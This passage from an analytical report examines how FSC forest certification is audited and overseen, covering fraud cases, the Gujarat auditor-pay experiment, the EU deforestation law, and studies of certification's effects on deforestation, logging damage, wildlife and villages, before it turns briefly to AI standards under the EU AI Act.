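Companies choose and pay the auditors who do that checking. A forest owner or factory hires one of the certifiers that ASI has accredited, and can switch to another if it dislikes the result. FSC's chambers write the standard, but a firm with a commercial interest in keeping its client decides whether the client meets it.

Competition among certifiers holds down fees, which helps small owners, but certifiers can also compete by being lenient. Suppose a certifier makes a profit of €2,000 a year from a client with four years left on its certificate. If reporting a problem creates a 30 per cent chance that the client leaves, the report costs the certifier an expected €2,400. If overlooking the problem carries a 2 per cent chance of discovery, and discovery would cost €40,000 in lost business, the expected cost is only €800. Reporting the problem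 costs the certifier less than overlooking it only when the chance of discovery is above 6 per cent.

These figures are invented, and most auditors probably don't think about their work this coldly. But if strict firms lose clients and lenient firms keep them, the market can become more lenient even if nobody decides to cheat.

### Who checks the certifiers

ASI's job is to make discovery more likely. Its assessors examine certifiers' work, watch auditors visiting clients and sometimes arrive unannounced. In mid-2025, for example, ASI spent five days in the Australian state of Victoria assessing a large American certifier, according to ASI's *SCS Global Services* (2025).

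If ASI finds a serious failing, it can demand a correction, suspend the certifier or narrow its accreditation. A suspended certifier may not take on new clients but continues to audit existing ones. ASI suspended BM Trada in February 2020 because it had not properly corrected its failure to detect a client's breaches, and lifted the suspension that September (FSC UK's *ASI suspends BM Trada* gives the dates). FSC Asia Pacific's *ASI suspends the accreditation of Russian Register for chain of custody certification* describes a suspension in India, where an unannounced visit showed that the certifier had not ensured its impartiality.

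Certifiers can also appeal ASI's decisions. In 2017 ASI suspended NEPCon, now called Preferred by Nature, from forest and chain-of-custody certification in Russia. NEPCon appealed within 24 hours, and ASI reversed the decision that November.

ASI acted more broadly in Myanmar, where it assessed every certifier over two years and found serious risks that companies were breaching FSC's labour requirements. It sanctioned certifiers, and most of the certified companies lost their certificates at least temporarily. According to FSC Asia Pacific's *Update on the implementation of the Core Labour Requirements in Myanmar*, these measures did not reduce the risks enough, so ASI decided to narrow the geographical scope of every certifier's accreditation.

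It is hard to tell how often ASI punishes certifiers. An FSC article marking ASI's twentieth anniversary (FSC, 2026) mentions one suspension, in December 2024, after ASI found evidence of "ghost audits", presumably audits that nobody carried out, but gives no total. FSC says that most certifiers meet or exceed its requirements and that ASI has found fewer major failings over the past decade. But ASI also began choosing its checks by risk during that decade, so the fall may partly reflect changes in how much and where it checked.

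### Logging in the breeding season

In 2020 Earthsight linked Ikea, a founding member of FSC, to illegally cut timber from certified Ukrainian forests. FSC published a long reply, which Earthsight's *Flatpacked Forests FAQ* (2020) reprints with rebuttals.

One dispute concerned a state forest enterprise at Velyky Bychkiv. Ukrainian law restricts sanitary felling, which means removing diseased or storm-damaged trees, from April to mid-June, when animals breed. The enterprise carried out such felling during those months, and Ukraine's State Environmental Inspectorate found that the enterprise had broken the law. The certifier did not mention this finding.

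FSC replied that certifiers and ASI understood the ban to cover only areas the local authority had designated, and that this felling took place outside them. Earthsight pointed out that, before publication, FSC had said the ban applied to all areas. FSC accepted that the differing interpretations caused "serious confusion" and asked the authorities for a ruling. FSC's narrower reading of the law may have been right, but a certifier that disagrees with a government inspector should at least report the disagreement.

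How auditors choose which parts of a forest to visit may explain other failures. FSC acknowledged that certifiers had no common method for choosing. Each picked sample plots according to logistics, conditions and the time available, and had to justify its choice in the audit report. Foresters at certified enterprises had told Earthsight that the audits were a sham, and Earthsight wanted random inspections.

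Choosing audit plots at random would help a great deal. If 5 of a forest's 100 plots contain illegal felling and an auditor visits 10 at random, the chance of finding at least one bad plot is 42 per cent. Over five annual audits under the same conditions, the chance rises to 93 per cent. If the company can steer the auditor away from those five plots, the chance is zero no matter how many years the audits continue.

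FSC defended its record by citing certificates it had withdrawn. After ASI's investigations, FSC suspended or terminated 18 Ukrainian certificates covering 22 companies, and at least 17 more holders lost their certificates or left the scheme. Earthsight answered that outsiders had uncovered the cases FSC cited. FSC had also cited ending the certification of 29 organisations, but Earthsight found that these all belonged to or supplied one charcoal exporter, which journalists and campaigners had exposed.

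Earthsight also complained that certifiers faced no significant penalty for certifying these companies. If that is right, the €40,000 in the earlier example falls to almost nothing, and even a high chance of discovery would not make honesty the more profitable choice. FSC also argued that leaving Ukraine would not help because only weaker schemes would remain. That is a good reason to stay, but also to hold the certifiers there to a higher standard.

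### Advice that the certifier did not take

In Brazil, the timber company Samise held an FSC certificate for a concession, and the federal agency ICMBio suspended its right to operate there for a period in 2023. In January 2024 the auditors recommended suspending the certificate because Samise had not resolved major breaches, but their employer, the certifier Imaflora, decided against it. FSC did not dispute this account, which comes from the questions in its *Company Response* (2026). It answered that such decisions belong to the certifier and that Imaflora was best placed to explain. Samise's certificate had been terminated by 24 March 2026.

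FSC's answers also showed how much the system relies on companies to report their own problems. FSC's rules do not specifically require a company to tell its certifier that a government has suspended its concession. If the certifier suspends the certificate, the company must notify its certified customers within three days. FSC updates its public database but does not warn customers directly, so a buyer who neither hears from the supplier nor checks the database may keep selling the timber as certified.

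Imaflora depends on its clients' fees, and it had the power to overrule the people who had inspected Samise. FSC's answers do not show that the fee influenced Imaflora, which may have believed that Samise would correct the breaches. In June 2026 FSC (2026) announced that it had referred a recent report on companies' reporting duties and certifiers' diligence to ASI for investigation. FSC did not name the report, but its statement mentioned illegal concession operations, so the report may well have concerned Samise.

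### Wood that exists only on invoices

A conscientious auditor can still miss fraud in the supply chain. A factory might buy 100 cubic metres of certified wood, add 200 cubic metres of uncertified wood, and sell 100 to each of three customers as certified. Each customer's auditor sees a valid certificate and a matching invoice. The factory's own auditor may see only the invoices for one sale. To discover the fraud, somebody has to add up what all three customers bought and compare it with the amount of certified wood the factory bought.

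Nobody routinely checks whether the volumes that buyers and sellers report match. Phil Guillery, FSC's integrity director from 2011 to 2021, told Holst in *Former FSC Integrity Director* that auditors checked whether a supplier had a certificate, but not whether the volumes matched. FSC found that one Chinese plywood company had told its certifier it made no sales with FSC claims while selling plywood to customers as certified. Investigators caught it by comparing the records of companies along the supply chain, a method called transaction verification. According to Mongabay's *FSC to vote on new traceability rules amid fraud allegations* (2025), such a check can take one to two years because much of the evidence is on paper, and by then the products have reached consumers.

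Guillery estimated that 20 to 30 per cent of the claims in the system were false. FSC (2025) replied that this estimate was outdated and unsupported by verified evidence, although an FSC official who spoke to Mongabay anonymously thought the true figure was probably higher. Laboratory tests offer firmer evidence. Earthsight's *Fraud at FSC Briefing* (2025) cites a study by World Forest ID, an organisation FSC helped to establish, which tested 52 certified samples and found that 46 per cent did not come from their declared origin. Earthsight calculated that at least 36 per cent of the FSC samples must have been wrong. A few dozen samples cannot represent the whole system, but they make it hard to believe that false claims are rare.

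Earthsight also counted ten frauds that FSC had confirmed on its website since 2017, and found that outsiders had apparently prompted nine of the investigations. FSC told Mongabay that its oversight was proactive and that journalists and campaigners were just some of its sources. It says it found irregularities on its own in the supply of paulownia, a light wood used in snowboards, and then blocked several companies.

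Penalties sometimes end early. In October 2022 FSC barred the Vietnamese wood-pellet maker An Viet Phat for three and a half years over false claims. The company blamed a mix-up of raw materials, according to Argus Media's *FSC suspends Vietnamese wood pellet producer AVP*. Earthsight's briefing reports that FSC let the company back after 14 months.

### The Gujarat experiment

Failures like these show that auditors paid by their clients can get things badly wrong, but they don't show that the payment is the cause. The best evidence on that comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, where Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran a two-year experiment with the state's pollution regulator, described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

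In 1996, Gujarat began requiring plants with a high potential to pollute to hire private auditors, who measured emissions three times a year and reported to the regulator. An audit firm could serve the same plant for no more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off firms that filed false reports. But plants that reported a payment to their auditor paid about 24,000 rupees on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant cost roughly 40,000, so some auditors were evidently not taking all the samples.

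The experiment covered all 473 eligible plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers picked about half of them at random for a different kind of audit:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20 per cent of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
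- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the engineers'. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Under the old system, auditors falsely reported 29 per cent of readings as within the legal limit, often placing them just below it. Under the new system, these false reports fell by 23 percentage points, or about 80 per cent. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully for the plants in the experiment than for the clients who paid them directly, so the improvement did not come from choosing more honest firms.

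The plants in the experiment also became cleaner. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of the other plants. The dirtiest plants made most of the cuts. They had the most to fear from accurate reports, because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties, including closure, for plants far above the limit.

The researchers introduced all the changes together, so the experiment cannot show how much each one contributed. Duflo and colleagues think the changes depend on one another. Higher pay without repeat checks would leave auditors free to take bribes, and without random assignment, auditors who were checked could still attract clients with a reputation for leniency. In the earlier example, random assignment removes the €2,400 that an honest certifier expects to lose, and repeat checks raise the chance of discovery well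 above 2 per cent.

| | Ordinary Gujarat audit | Experimental audit | FSC audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random | The company |
| Who pays | The plant | A central fund | The company |
| Price | Set by the market | Fixed, later linked to accuracy | Set by the market |
| Repeat checks | Very few | A random 20 per cent of readings | ASI's checks, chosen by risk |
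| Can the company avoid the audit? | Not legally | Not legally | Yes, by leaving FSC |

Duflo and colleagues caution that their results may not apply to other sectors, and forest certification differs in two important ways. An engineer can measure smoke from the same chimney ten days later and compare the numbers, but a second auditor who asks whether a community gave its consent may hear a different answer even if the first auditor reported honestly. Gujarat's plants also had no lawful way to refuse the auditor they were given, whereas a timber company that dislikes FSC's choice of auditor can move its forest to a PEFC scheme.

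### What FSC's members decided

FSC has considered changing who pays. In 2017 its members passed Motion 61, on threats to the integrity of the system, after discussions about direct payments from loggers to certifiers. FSC commissioned a study, which Earthsight saw. Earthsight reports that the study acknowledged the threat and recommended research into how deep and widespread the problem was. At the online assembly in 2021, FSC cited fears of higher costs and poor uptake and closed the discussion. Both fears are reasonable, since the Gujarat audits cost nearly twice the usual price and companies can leave FSC. But a trial in one country, with a central fund and assigned certifiers, would have shown how many companies left.

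Members have gone further on tracking wood. After the economic chamber vetoed volume tracking in Bali, Kingfisher, the British retail group that owns B&Q, proposed a new version, Motion 30, for Panama, and WWF seconded it. Every company with a chain-of-custody certificate would report the volume and species of each certified sale online, and the customer would confirm it (Robinson, 2025, *FSC General Assembly 2025*). This would expose the factory in the example, because its three customers would confirm buying 300 cubic metres in total when it had bought only 100.

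Motion 30 passed, but before introducing the system FSC must assess its costs and effects and then draw up a roadmap with a target date of 2030. FSC's *Voices from the General Assembly* (2025) calls implementation by then "possible" and says the next assembly will review the work in 2028. Earthsight had wanted members to adopt the system without another vote. Jason Grant, who led WWF's work on the motion, told Mongabay that moving too fast could "break the system". His concern is reasonable, since more than 68,000 certificate holders would have to use it. But even if FSC meets its target, eight years will have passed since the veto in Bali.

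The system would do little to improve the forest audits themselves. Tracking would not have revealed felling in the breeding season at Velyky Bychkiv or prevented Imaflora from overruling its auditors. Motion 26 addressed these problems more directly. Its proposer was from ATIBT, a tropical timber association in the economic chamber, and members of the social and environmental chambers seconded it. The version in ATIBT's *Improving Auditor Competence and Audit Quality in FSC Certification* (2025) would have required forest auditors to have more experience and training, tightened ASI's supervision and examined whether FSC should play a larger part in it. A leaflet for the motion, ATIBT's *Strengthening FSC Auditor Expertise, Oversight and Accountability* (2025), cited auditors without the right expertise and poor control of subcontractors as problems.

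ATIBT's text argued that FSC had "limited influence" over ASI's processes, which is odd because FSC owns ASI. But some distance is useful, because FSC earns money and prestige from a large certified area and might be tempted to protect certifiers that enlarge it. FSC's members had already voted for formal rules on its relationship with ASI in 2022, in Motion 31, but FSC began drafting them only in December 2025.

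Motion 26 failed, as did Motion 25, "Ensuring & Strengthening Integrity in FSC Certification". In remarks FSC Africa published, Babatunde Olarewaju also objected to the rejection of Motion 25. FSC published no count by chamber for either motion. An industry association proposed Motion 26, perhaps because inconsistent audits also hurt companies that follow the rules, so the motion is not a simple case of industry resisting oversight.

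Two weeks before the assembly, FSC had said that integrity "cannot depend on audits alone". It already combines wood testing, transaction verification and auditor training in a programme covering more than 800 certificate holders in Europe and Asia. This is a sensible response to supply chain fraud, where laboratory tests or transaction records can show that an invoice is wrong. Forest audits need similar checks, such as satellite images or unannounced second visits to random plots.

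### Why European law does not accept a certificate as proof

The European Union's deforestation regulation leaves FSC with a smaller role than it wanted. Timber and other products the law covers may be sold in the EU only if they come from land not deforested since 31 December 2020 and their producers followed the laws of their own country. The business that places them on the market must submit a statement that it has checked both conditions, and it is responsible for the result. It may use a certificate when it assesses the risk, but not in place of its own checks, according to Forest Policy's *EU Regulation on Deforestation-free Products (EUDR)*.

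There are good reasons why a certificate is not enough to comply with the regulation. If it were, importers could pass their legal responsibility to a certifier that the supplier had chosen and paid. A certificate also shows that a company met a standard at the time of its audit, while the regulation requires importers to know where the timber in each shipment grew. FSC's chain-of-custody rules cannot establish that for most products. An importer relying on Samise's certificate in 2024 would not have learned that the auditors wanted it suspended.

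The EU accepts a FLEGT licence as proof that timber was legally produced, although the importer must still show that the timber is free of deforestation. The government of the producing country issues the licence under an agreement with the EU. A government can be corrupt or careless too, but it answers to the EU under the agreement and does not lose a client when it refuses a licence.

After repeated delays, the EU's deforestation regulation applies from 30 December 2026, and from 30 June 2027 for most micro and small businesses. The European Commission's *Delay until December 2026 and other developments in the implementation* gives these dates, which the Commission has since confirmed, according to Green Queen's *EU Confirms 2026 Deadline for Deforestation Regulation Amid US Pressure*.

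FSC's members responded in Panama by passing Motion 34, which calls on FSC to seek more recognition under laws like this one. FSC already offers an extra certificate, the Regulatory Module, to help companies comply. According to Earthsight's briefing, only four forest managers and eight chain-of-custody companies had obtained it by mid-October 2025.

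## What certification has changed in forests

A certificate that does not satisfy European law could still do good in the forest. Certified forests usually look better than others, but *Impacts of certification, uncertified concessions, and protected areas on forest loss* (Panlasigui, Rico-Straffon and colleagues, 2018) found that certification explained almost none of the difference in southern Cameroon. Satellite images showed that logging concessions there with an FSC certificate lost 0.21 per cent of their forest between 2000 and 2013, while concessions without one lost 0.44 per cent. Forests outside any concession, national park or hunting zone lost 2.3 per cent.

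### Comparing like with like

In Gujarat, researchers randomly chose which industrial plants got the new audits. Forest companies, however, decide whether to apply for a certificate, and those that apply tend to have the least to change. A company that already leaves trees standing along its streams pays little more than the audit fee, while one that would have to retrain its crews and harvest less will probably not apply.

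In Mexico, the early promoters of certification sought out forests that were already well managed. *Does Eco-certification Stem Tropical Deforestation?* (Blackman, Goff and Rivera Planter, 2015) compared 64 forest holdings that had an FSC certificate at some point with 2,946 that never had one. The certified holdings averaged about 19,200 hectares and the others about 3,200. Communities owned 94 per cent of the certified holdings but only 39 per cent of the others, and the certified holdings were in districts with little more than half the population density of the others' districts. These differences can affect how much forest people clear, regardless of certification. The managers' skill and attitudes probably differ too, but no database records them.

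Researchers deal with this in two ways, and the better studies use both. They match each certified forest with uncertified ones that resemble it in things they can measure, such as slope and distance to a road. They also compare how much each group changed after certification, a method called difference-in-differences, which removes any fixed difference between the groups even if nobody has measured it. These invented figures show how much the choice of method matters:

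| Forest lost each year (%) | Before certification | After certification | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certified forests | 0.40 | 0.50 | +0.10 |
| Similar uncertified forests | 0.60 | 0.70 | +0.10 |
| All uncertified forests | 1.70 | 2.00 | +0.30 |

Certification did not slow the loss of these forests. After certification, the certified forests lost 0.50 per cent a year and the others lost 2.00 per cent, but most of the uncertified forests lie closer to roads and farms. Matching to account for this reduces the gap from 1.5 points to 0.20, and the certified forests already had that 0.20-point lead before they were certified.

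Either method can mislead when used alone. Comparing changes without matching would show a saving of 0.20 points, because losses rose by 0.30 in all uncertified forests and by only 0.10 in certified ones. Following only the certified forests would suggest that certification increased losses. Panlasigui and colleagues faced this problem in Cameroon, where most certificates dated from later years, when forest loss was rising everywhere.

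The combined method assumes that both groups would have changed in the same way without the certificate. In Cameroon the two groups had followed similar trends before certification, which supports the assumption. But no statistical check can rule out that a company hired a better manager and applied for a certificate in the same year.

### Deforestation

Few studies meet these requirements. *Effectiveness of certification and land tenure interventions to conserve forests* (Doswald, Murat and Prowse, 2025) reviews evaluations from developing countries for the Green Climate Fund, which finances climate projects there. It includes only studies designed to isolate cause and effect. Five studies of certification qualified, one of them about coffee, but they measured such different things that the reviewers could not combine their results.

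The Ethiopian coffee study and a study of logging in Indonesia found less deforestation. Two studies in Latin America found no significant effect. The fifth, by Rana and Sills in 2018, found some reduction in Indonesia, none in Gabon and an increase in Brazil. But in 2024 the same two researchers reported that certification had made deforestation less likely in the Brazilian Amazon, so results can differ even when the same team studies the same country.

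*Effectiveness and economic viability of forest certification* (Wolff and Schweinle, 2022), a less strict review of 98 empirical studies published between 1993 and 2021, reached more favourable results. Of the studies that examined deforestation, 54 per cent found a benefit and 46 per cent found no effect. Counting studies this way gives crude comparisons as much weight as careful ones, and Blackman and colleagues note that studies that ignore selection tend to reach more optimistic conclusions. The stricter review is the better guide, though it rests on very few cases.

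Blackman and colleagues tracked forest clearing in Mexico each year from 2001 to 2012. They matched each certified holding with up to four similar ones in the same region, for a sample of 205 holdings, and controlled for fixed differences between holdings and nationwide changes from year to year. Clearing averaged 0.11 per cent of a holding a year. Certified holdings cleared about 0.03 percentage points more than their matches, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. The researchers also found no effect in the two years before certification, in the first five years after it, in particular regions or in forests where loggers select individual trees.

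This is a careful study, but its margin of error is wide relative to the low rate of clearing. By a rough calculation from the published figures, certification could have reduced clearing by about a quarter without the study detecting it. Some certificates also covered only part of a holding, which would dilute any benefit.

The most favourable tropical result comes from Kalimantan, the Indonesian part of Borneo. Miteva, Loucks and Pattanayak (2015), in *Social and Environmental Impacts of Forest Management Certification in Indonesia*, compared 67 villages overlapping four certified concessions with similar villages in uncertified ones. They estimated that certification had left average forest cover about 5 percentage points higher by 2008, but the result is statistically significant only at the 10 per cent level, not the usual 5 per cent.

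The way Miteva and colleagues calculated the effect also gives some reason for doubt. Their formula subtracts the forest lost between 2006 and 2008 from the forest lost between 2000 and 2006, so it compares a two-year loss with a six-year one. Suppose a certified village steadily loses 1.5 points of cover a year and its match loses 0.5. The certified village scores 9 − 3 = 6 and its match 3 − 1 = 2, so certification appears to have saved 4 points of cover although neither rate changed. Miteva and colleagues say the raw data showed certified areas recovering faster after 2006, which makes this problem less likely to explain their result, but using annual rates would have avoided it.

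In Chile, Heilmayr and Lambin (2016) used matching and before-and-after comparison to study land where companies could replace natural forest with plantations. They found that FSC certification reduced such conversion by 13 per cent, according to *Does forest management certification halt forest loss at country level?* by Dröge, Depoorter and colleagues. FSC's rules dealt directly with conversion, and the companies seeking certificates could stop it. In much of the tropics, by contrast, farmers clear the forest, and the logging company may have little influence over them.

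In Cameroon, Panlasigui and colleagues compared 20 concessions certified between 2005 and 2010, covering 14,842 square kilometres, with 94 uncertified ones covering 56,289. They matched sample points across these forests and tracked each one every year. Certification reduced annual forest loss by 0.02 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. One region, the East, had a significant reduction, but of only 0.03 points.

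Uncertified concessions lost less forest than similar areas outside any concession, by 0.13 points a year on average and almost 0.9 points in the coastal region around the port of Douala. A company with exclusive rights to the timber has reason to keep other people out, with or without a certificate. The researchers could not test certification around Douala, where the pressure on forests was greatest. WWF, one of FSC's oldest supporters, funded the study and employed one of its authors, so bias against FSC is unlikely to explain the disappointing result.

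Rico-Straffon et al. (2023) used satellite data from 2002 to 2018 to estimate the effects of logging concessions in Peru separately from the effects of certifying them. According to Dröge and colleagues, an earlier 2018 version of this research found that certification reduced forest loss by 0.1 per cent in one of three regions, and a separate 2019 study found no difference between certified and uncertified concessions in the Peruvian Amazon.

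Dröge and colleagues (2025) analysed 122 countries from 2005 to 2019, and Taylor, Evans and Lindenmayer (2026), in *Forest loss persists despite certification and protection*, analysed countries worldwide from 2013 to 2023. Neither study found that countries with more certified forest lost less forest, whether the certificates came from FSC or PEFC. Two earlier international analyses had linked FSC certification to less deforestation, but they relied on figures that governments report to the United Nations. Those figures count a felled area as forest if the owner intends to let trees grow back.

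National figures on forest loss are poorly suited to measuring the effect of certification. If a country has certified 5 per cent of its forest and certification halves the losses there, national losses fall by only 2.5 per cent, which a change in the weather or the price of beef could easily hide. Countries with stronger institutions may also have more certificates and better-protected forests.

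Researchers use national figures partly because neither FSC nor PEFC publishes a complete map of its certified forests. According to Taylor and colleagues, FSC has this data but releases only the locations that certificate holders volunteer. FSC could let others test its claims at little expense by publishing the boundaries. It could also offer free audits to a random half of the small owners on a waiting list, which would be close to the Gujarat design.

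### Where the certified forests are

Any effects of certification are mostly outside the tropics. Dröge and colleagues estimate that about 85 per cent of the world's certified forest is in Europe and North America. According to Taylor and colleagues, FSC's largest regional totals in 2023 were 60.1 million hectares in North America, 28.5 million in northern Europe and 16.2 million in South America. PEFC's were 163.7 million in North America, 49.1 million in northern Europe and 20.9 million in western Europe.

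Forest loss has a different geography, although this is hard to see in the totals. Between 2013 and 2023, satellites recorded the loss of about 57 million hectares of tree canopy in Russia, 57 million in North America and 56 million in South America. But fire caused three quarters of the Russian loss and more than half of the North American loss, and trees often grow back after a fire. Logged forests in these regions generally grow back too. Causes other than fire accounted for 44.5 million hectares of loss in South America and 31.9 million in south-eastern Asia. In both regions, people often clear forest permanently for crops and cattle.

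The small certified area in the tropics limits what certification can do for the world's forests. Dröge and colleagues cite annual losses of 3.8 to 4.1 million hectares of tropical primary forest, meaning forest that people have never cleared. If FSC's 13.5 million tropical hectares would otherwise shrink by 0.5 per cent a year, and certification stopped this entirely, it would save 67,500 hectares a year, less than 2 per cent of those losses. The assumed rate is generous, because Cameroon's uncertified concessions lost less than 0.5 per cent over thirteen years.

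FSC's founders wanted to offer tropical producers something better than a boycott, but the producers who joined were mainly in countries that already had working forest laws. Dröge and colleagues attribute the low uptake in the tropics to high costs and weak governance. A timber certificate also has no benefit for a farmer who clears forest to plant soya.

### Logging damage

Certification might still make logging less destructive, for example by getting crews to plan their tracks in advance or to fell trees without crushing others nearby. In Wolff and Schweinle's review, 70 per cent of the studies of forest degradation found a benefit, compared with 54 per cent for deforestation, but the stronger evidence is again less encouraging.

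According to Dröge and colleagues, Villalobos and colleagues (2018) matched certified forests in Sweden with similar uncertified ones and found that neither FSC nor PEFC had reduced degradation. A 2015 Swedish study found that neither scheme made owners more likely to obey the rules protecting valuable habitats. In the boreal forests of Russia, Blumröder and colleagues found as much timber harvesting and large-scale clear-cutting on certified sites as on others. Clear-cutting is common in both countries, so if FSC's rules had greatly restricted it, these studies would probably have shown it.

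Some field studies in the tropics found better logging practices in certified forests. In Gabon, Medjibe and colleagues (2013) found narrower roads and tracks, and signs of less damage to the remaining trees, in a certified concession than in a neighbouring conventional one. Miteva and colleagues point out that such a comparison cannot support firm conclusions, and two neighbouring companies may differ in many other ways. In Honduras, certified plots had gentler logging practices but fewer young trees growing back. A wider review by Burivalova and colleagues (2017) found that certified or low-impact logging did better than conventional logging on 76 per cent of the environmental measures it examined. Because the review combined the two, some of the improvement may come from low-impact methods that a company could adopt without a certificate.

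Kalimantan's certified villages gained forest cover overall but also had about 4 square kilometres more perforated forest, or forest bordering gaps in the canopy. Miteva and colleagues attribute this to selective logging, in which crews take scattered trees and leave the rest. If so, the gaps are a drawback of keeping the forest as a source of timber, and whether they matter depends on what would otherwise have happened to the land.

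Satellites miss much of the damage that logging does to surrounding trees. Each point in the Cameroon study covered 30 metres by 30 metres, and loggers there took less than one tree per hectare in 2006. Whether a crew smashed ten trees to remove one or took it out cleanly, the map of forest loss might look the same. To measure the difference, somebody has to count the damaged trees on the ground.

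### Wildlife

The clearest evidence that certification helps concerns animals. Logging roads let hunters reach new parts of a forest, where they can kill off the large mammals even if the trees remain. FSC-certified companies are supposed to close old roads, ban the transport of wild meat, provide workers and their families with other meat, and send out rangers.

Zwerts, Sterck and colleagues (2024), in *FSC-certified forest management benefits large mammals compared to non-FSC*, studied the effects of certification on mammals in Gabon and the Republic of Congo. They paired seven certified concessions with seven nearby uncertified ones and set up 28 to 36 automatic cameras in each, a kilometre apart on a grid. They identified 55 mammal species in almost 1.3 million photographs and compared how often each kind of animal passed a camera in the certified and uncertified concessions.

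| Animals | Encounter rate in certified concessions compared with uncertified |
|---|---|
| All mammals | 1.5 times as high |
| Over 100 kg | 2.7 times |
| 30–100 kg | 2.5 times |
| 10–30 kg | 3.5 times |
| Under 10 kg | No difference |
| Forest elephants | 2.5 times |
| Primates | 1.8 times |
| Pangolins and rodents | No difference |

Hunters prefer larger animals, and larger animals recover more slowly, so the pattern is consistent with less hunting in certified concessions. The researchers also found fewer signs of hunting there. Animals there may have been more active rather than more numerous, since cameras record one elephant passing twice the same way as two elephants. Zwerts and colleagues doubt that activity alone explains such consistent differences.

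Animals over 10 kilograms were more common on the certified side in all seven pairs. If certification made no difference and each pair were a coin toss, the probability of that result would be 1 in 128, so chance is a poor explanation. Selection could still explain it, because companies that already kept poachers out might have found it easier to get the certificate. The researchers chose pairs with similar elevation and distances to roads, rivers, villages and protected areas, but they had no photographs from before certification. The study therefore matches the earlier table's comparison of certified forests with similar uncertified ones in the final year only. It also left out one certified company that refused access, which could have made the certified concessions look better.

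The result is still strong for this field, because FSC requires specific action against hunting and the difference appeared in the animals that such action should protect. It would be stronger if researchers put cameras in concessions about to apply for a certificate and returned five years later.

The evidence on other wildlife is mixed. *FSC forest certification effects on biodiversity* (Matias et al., 2024) combined results from 57 studies and found a greater variety of plants in certified areas, while effects on mammals varied by species. Dröge and colleagues add that many of the effects in that analysis were neutral. A study of several sites found no effect on the number of bird species, and recordings in Gabon suggested a similar variety of calling animals in certified and uncertified forests. Birds can fly in from elsewhere, so they may be a poor test of how one company manages its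 land.

### Workers, villages and prices

FSC's standards also cover workplace safety, pay and relations with local people. Studies in the Congo Basin reported better working and living conditions for employees of certified companies, and more sharing of benefits with neighbouring communities. Doswald and colleagues found only one study of livelihoods that met their criteria, the one from Kalimantan.

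Compared with matched villages, the certified villages became about 33 percentage points less likely to rely mainly on firewood and 32 points less likely to report respiratory infections. Reports of air pollution fell by 31 points. In 2008 the certified villages averaged 0.3 malnourished people each, compared with 0.94 in the matched villages. Street lighting and the number of health centres did not change significantly.

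Such large changes within about two years of certification are hard to believe in full. Village leaders supplied the information, and the malnutrition figure comes from a single year, so it does not account for differences that existed before certification. All 67 certified villages were in the concessions of four companies, so one unusually generous company, rather than FSC, could explain much of the result. Effects on Indigenous peoples' power over their land are even harder to measure, but the interviews with Sámi herders in Sweden suggested that they were small.

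Owners mostly want to know whether a certificate pays, through a higher price per cubic metre or access to buyers who accept only certified wood. Of the studies of economic viability that Wolff and Schweinle reviewed, half found a positive effect, a third found a negative one and the rest had mixed results. Viability includes costs as well as income, so these figures do not show how much more buyers paid. The studies of Mexico, Indonesia and Cameroon did not record prices, which is a serious gap because the system relies on the market rewarding better forestry.

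Mexican owners' decisions provide indirect evidence of certification's effects. At least 100 holdings obtained an FSC certificate after 1996, but only 48 had one in 2015. Owners in the north had wanted access to European buyers, while government agencies and donors had encouraged certification in the south with subsidies and other incentives. Owners who let a certificate lapse presumably judged that it was no longer worth the cost, though some may simply have stopped logging.

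A company may also sell less timber under certification. Cerutti and colleagues estimated in 2011 that FSC certification had reduced harvests in Cameroon by 18 per cent, although their method could not firmly establish the cause. A company that harvests 18 per cent less needs a price about 22 per cent higher to keep the same revenue, before paying for an audit. If buyers offer less than that, certification makes sense mainly for companies that already harvested carefully and so have the least to improve.

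### Why the effects are often small

Many certified forests had little deforestation to prevent. The average holding in the Mexican study covered 3,645 hectares and lost less than four hectares a year. If certification had prevented a quarter of that loss, it would have saved about one hectare a year.

Companies that apply may also have to change little to meet the standard. Auditors issue corrective action requests, which list what a company must change to get or keep its certificate. In Bolivia, most requests concerned minor failings that companies could easily correct. In Mexico, more than 1,000 requests to 35 holdings were mostly about procedures, and focused on social, economic and legal matters rather than changes in the forest.

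Newsom and Hewitt (2005) read the requests more favourably. They examined 129 certified operations in 21 countries and found that most requests were for real changes on the ground. The findings may differ because the samples included different companies or because the researchers defined a minor change differently. But a request shows only what an auditor asked for, and an auditor who depends on the client's fee may accept less.

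Weak government enforcement makes this worse. Ebeling and Yasué interviewed timber companies and landowners in Ecuador and Bolivia, and concluded in 2009 that certification was unlikely to bring large environmental benefits where the state had little capacity to control forestry. A company that can log illegally at low cost gives up a great deal by accepting strict rules, so it has little reason to apply. Mexican officials had promoted FSC because they lacked inspectors of their own. Certification can add to government enforcement, but the evidence suggests it is unlikely to replace it.

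None of these explanations is enough on its own. If the standard were always trivial, the differences in hunting and large mammals in Central Africa would be surprising. The Chilean and Central African results suggest that certification works best where it restricts something the company controls, such as planting pine on cleared land or leaving a road open to hunters. Two cases are too few to establish this, and selection could still explain part of the Central African result.

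Some benefits may also need longer to appear. The Cameroon study covered at most eight years after the first certificates, in forests that companies log on a 30-year cycle. A company that spares young trees today will have more timber to cut at the next harvest, but none of the satellite studies has run long enough to measure the gain.

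## Who sits on AI standards bodies

Certifying AI, like certifying forests, requires a written standard, and the people who write it decide how strict it is. The bodies that write formal AI standards count votes by country, whereas FSC divides votes among interest groups. Much of the contest over a standard's content takes place before the vote.

### The committee behind the EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, imposes its main requirements on "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants or helps run a power grid. Companies must reduce the risks of these systems until the remaining risk is acceptable, but the Act does not say how much risk is acceptable. The European Commission asked two private standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, to fill in such details. If the Commission approves their text and cites it in the EU's Official Journal,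 a company that follows it gets a presumption of conformity, meaning authorities assume it has met the matching part of the law. Companies may comply in other ways, but this is the easiest.

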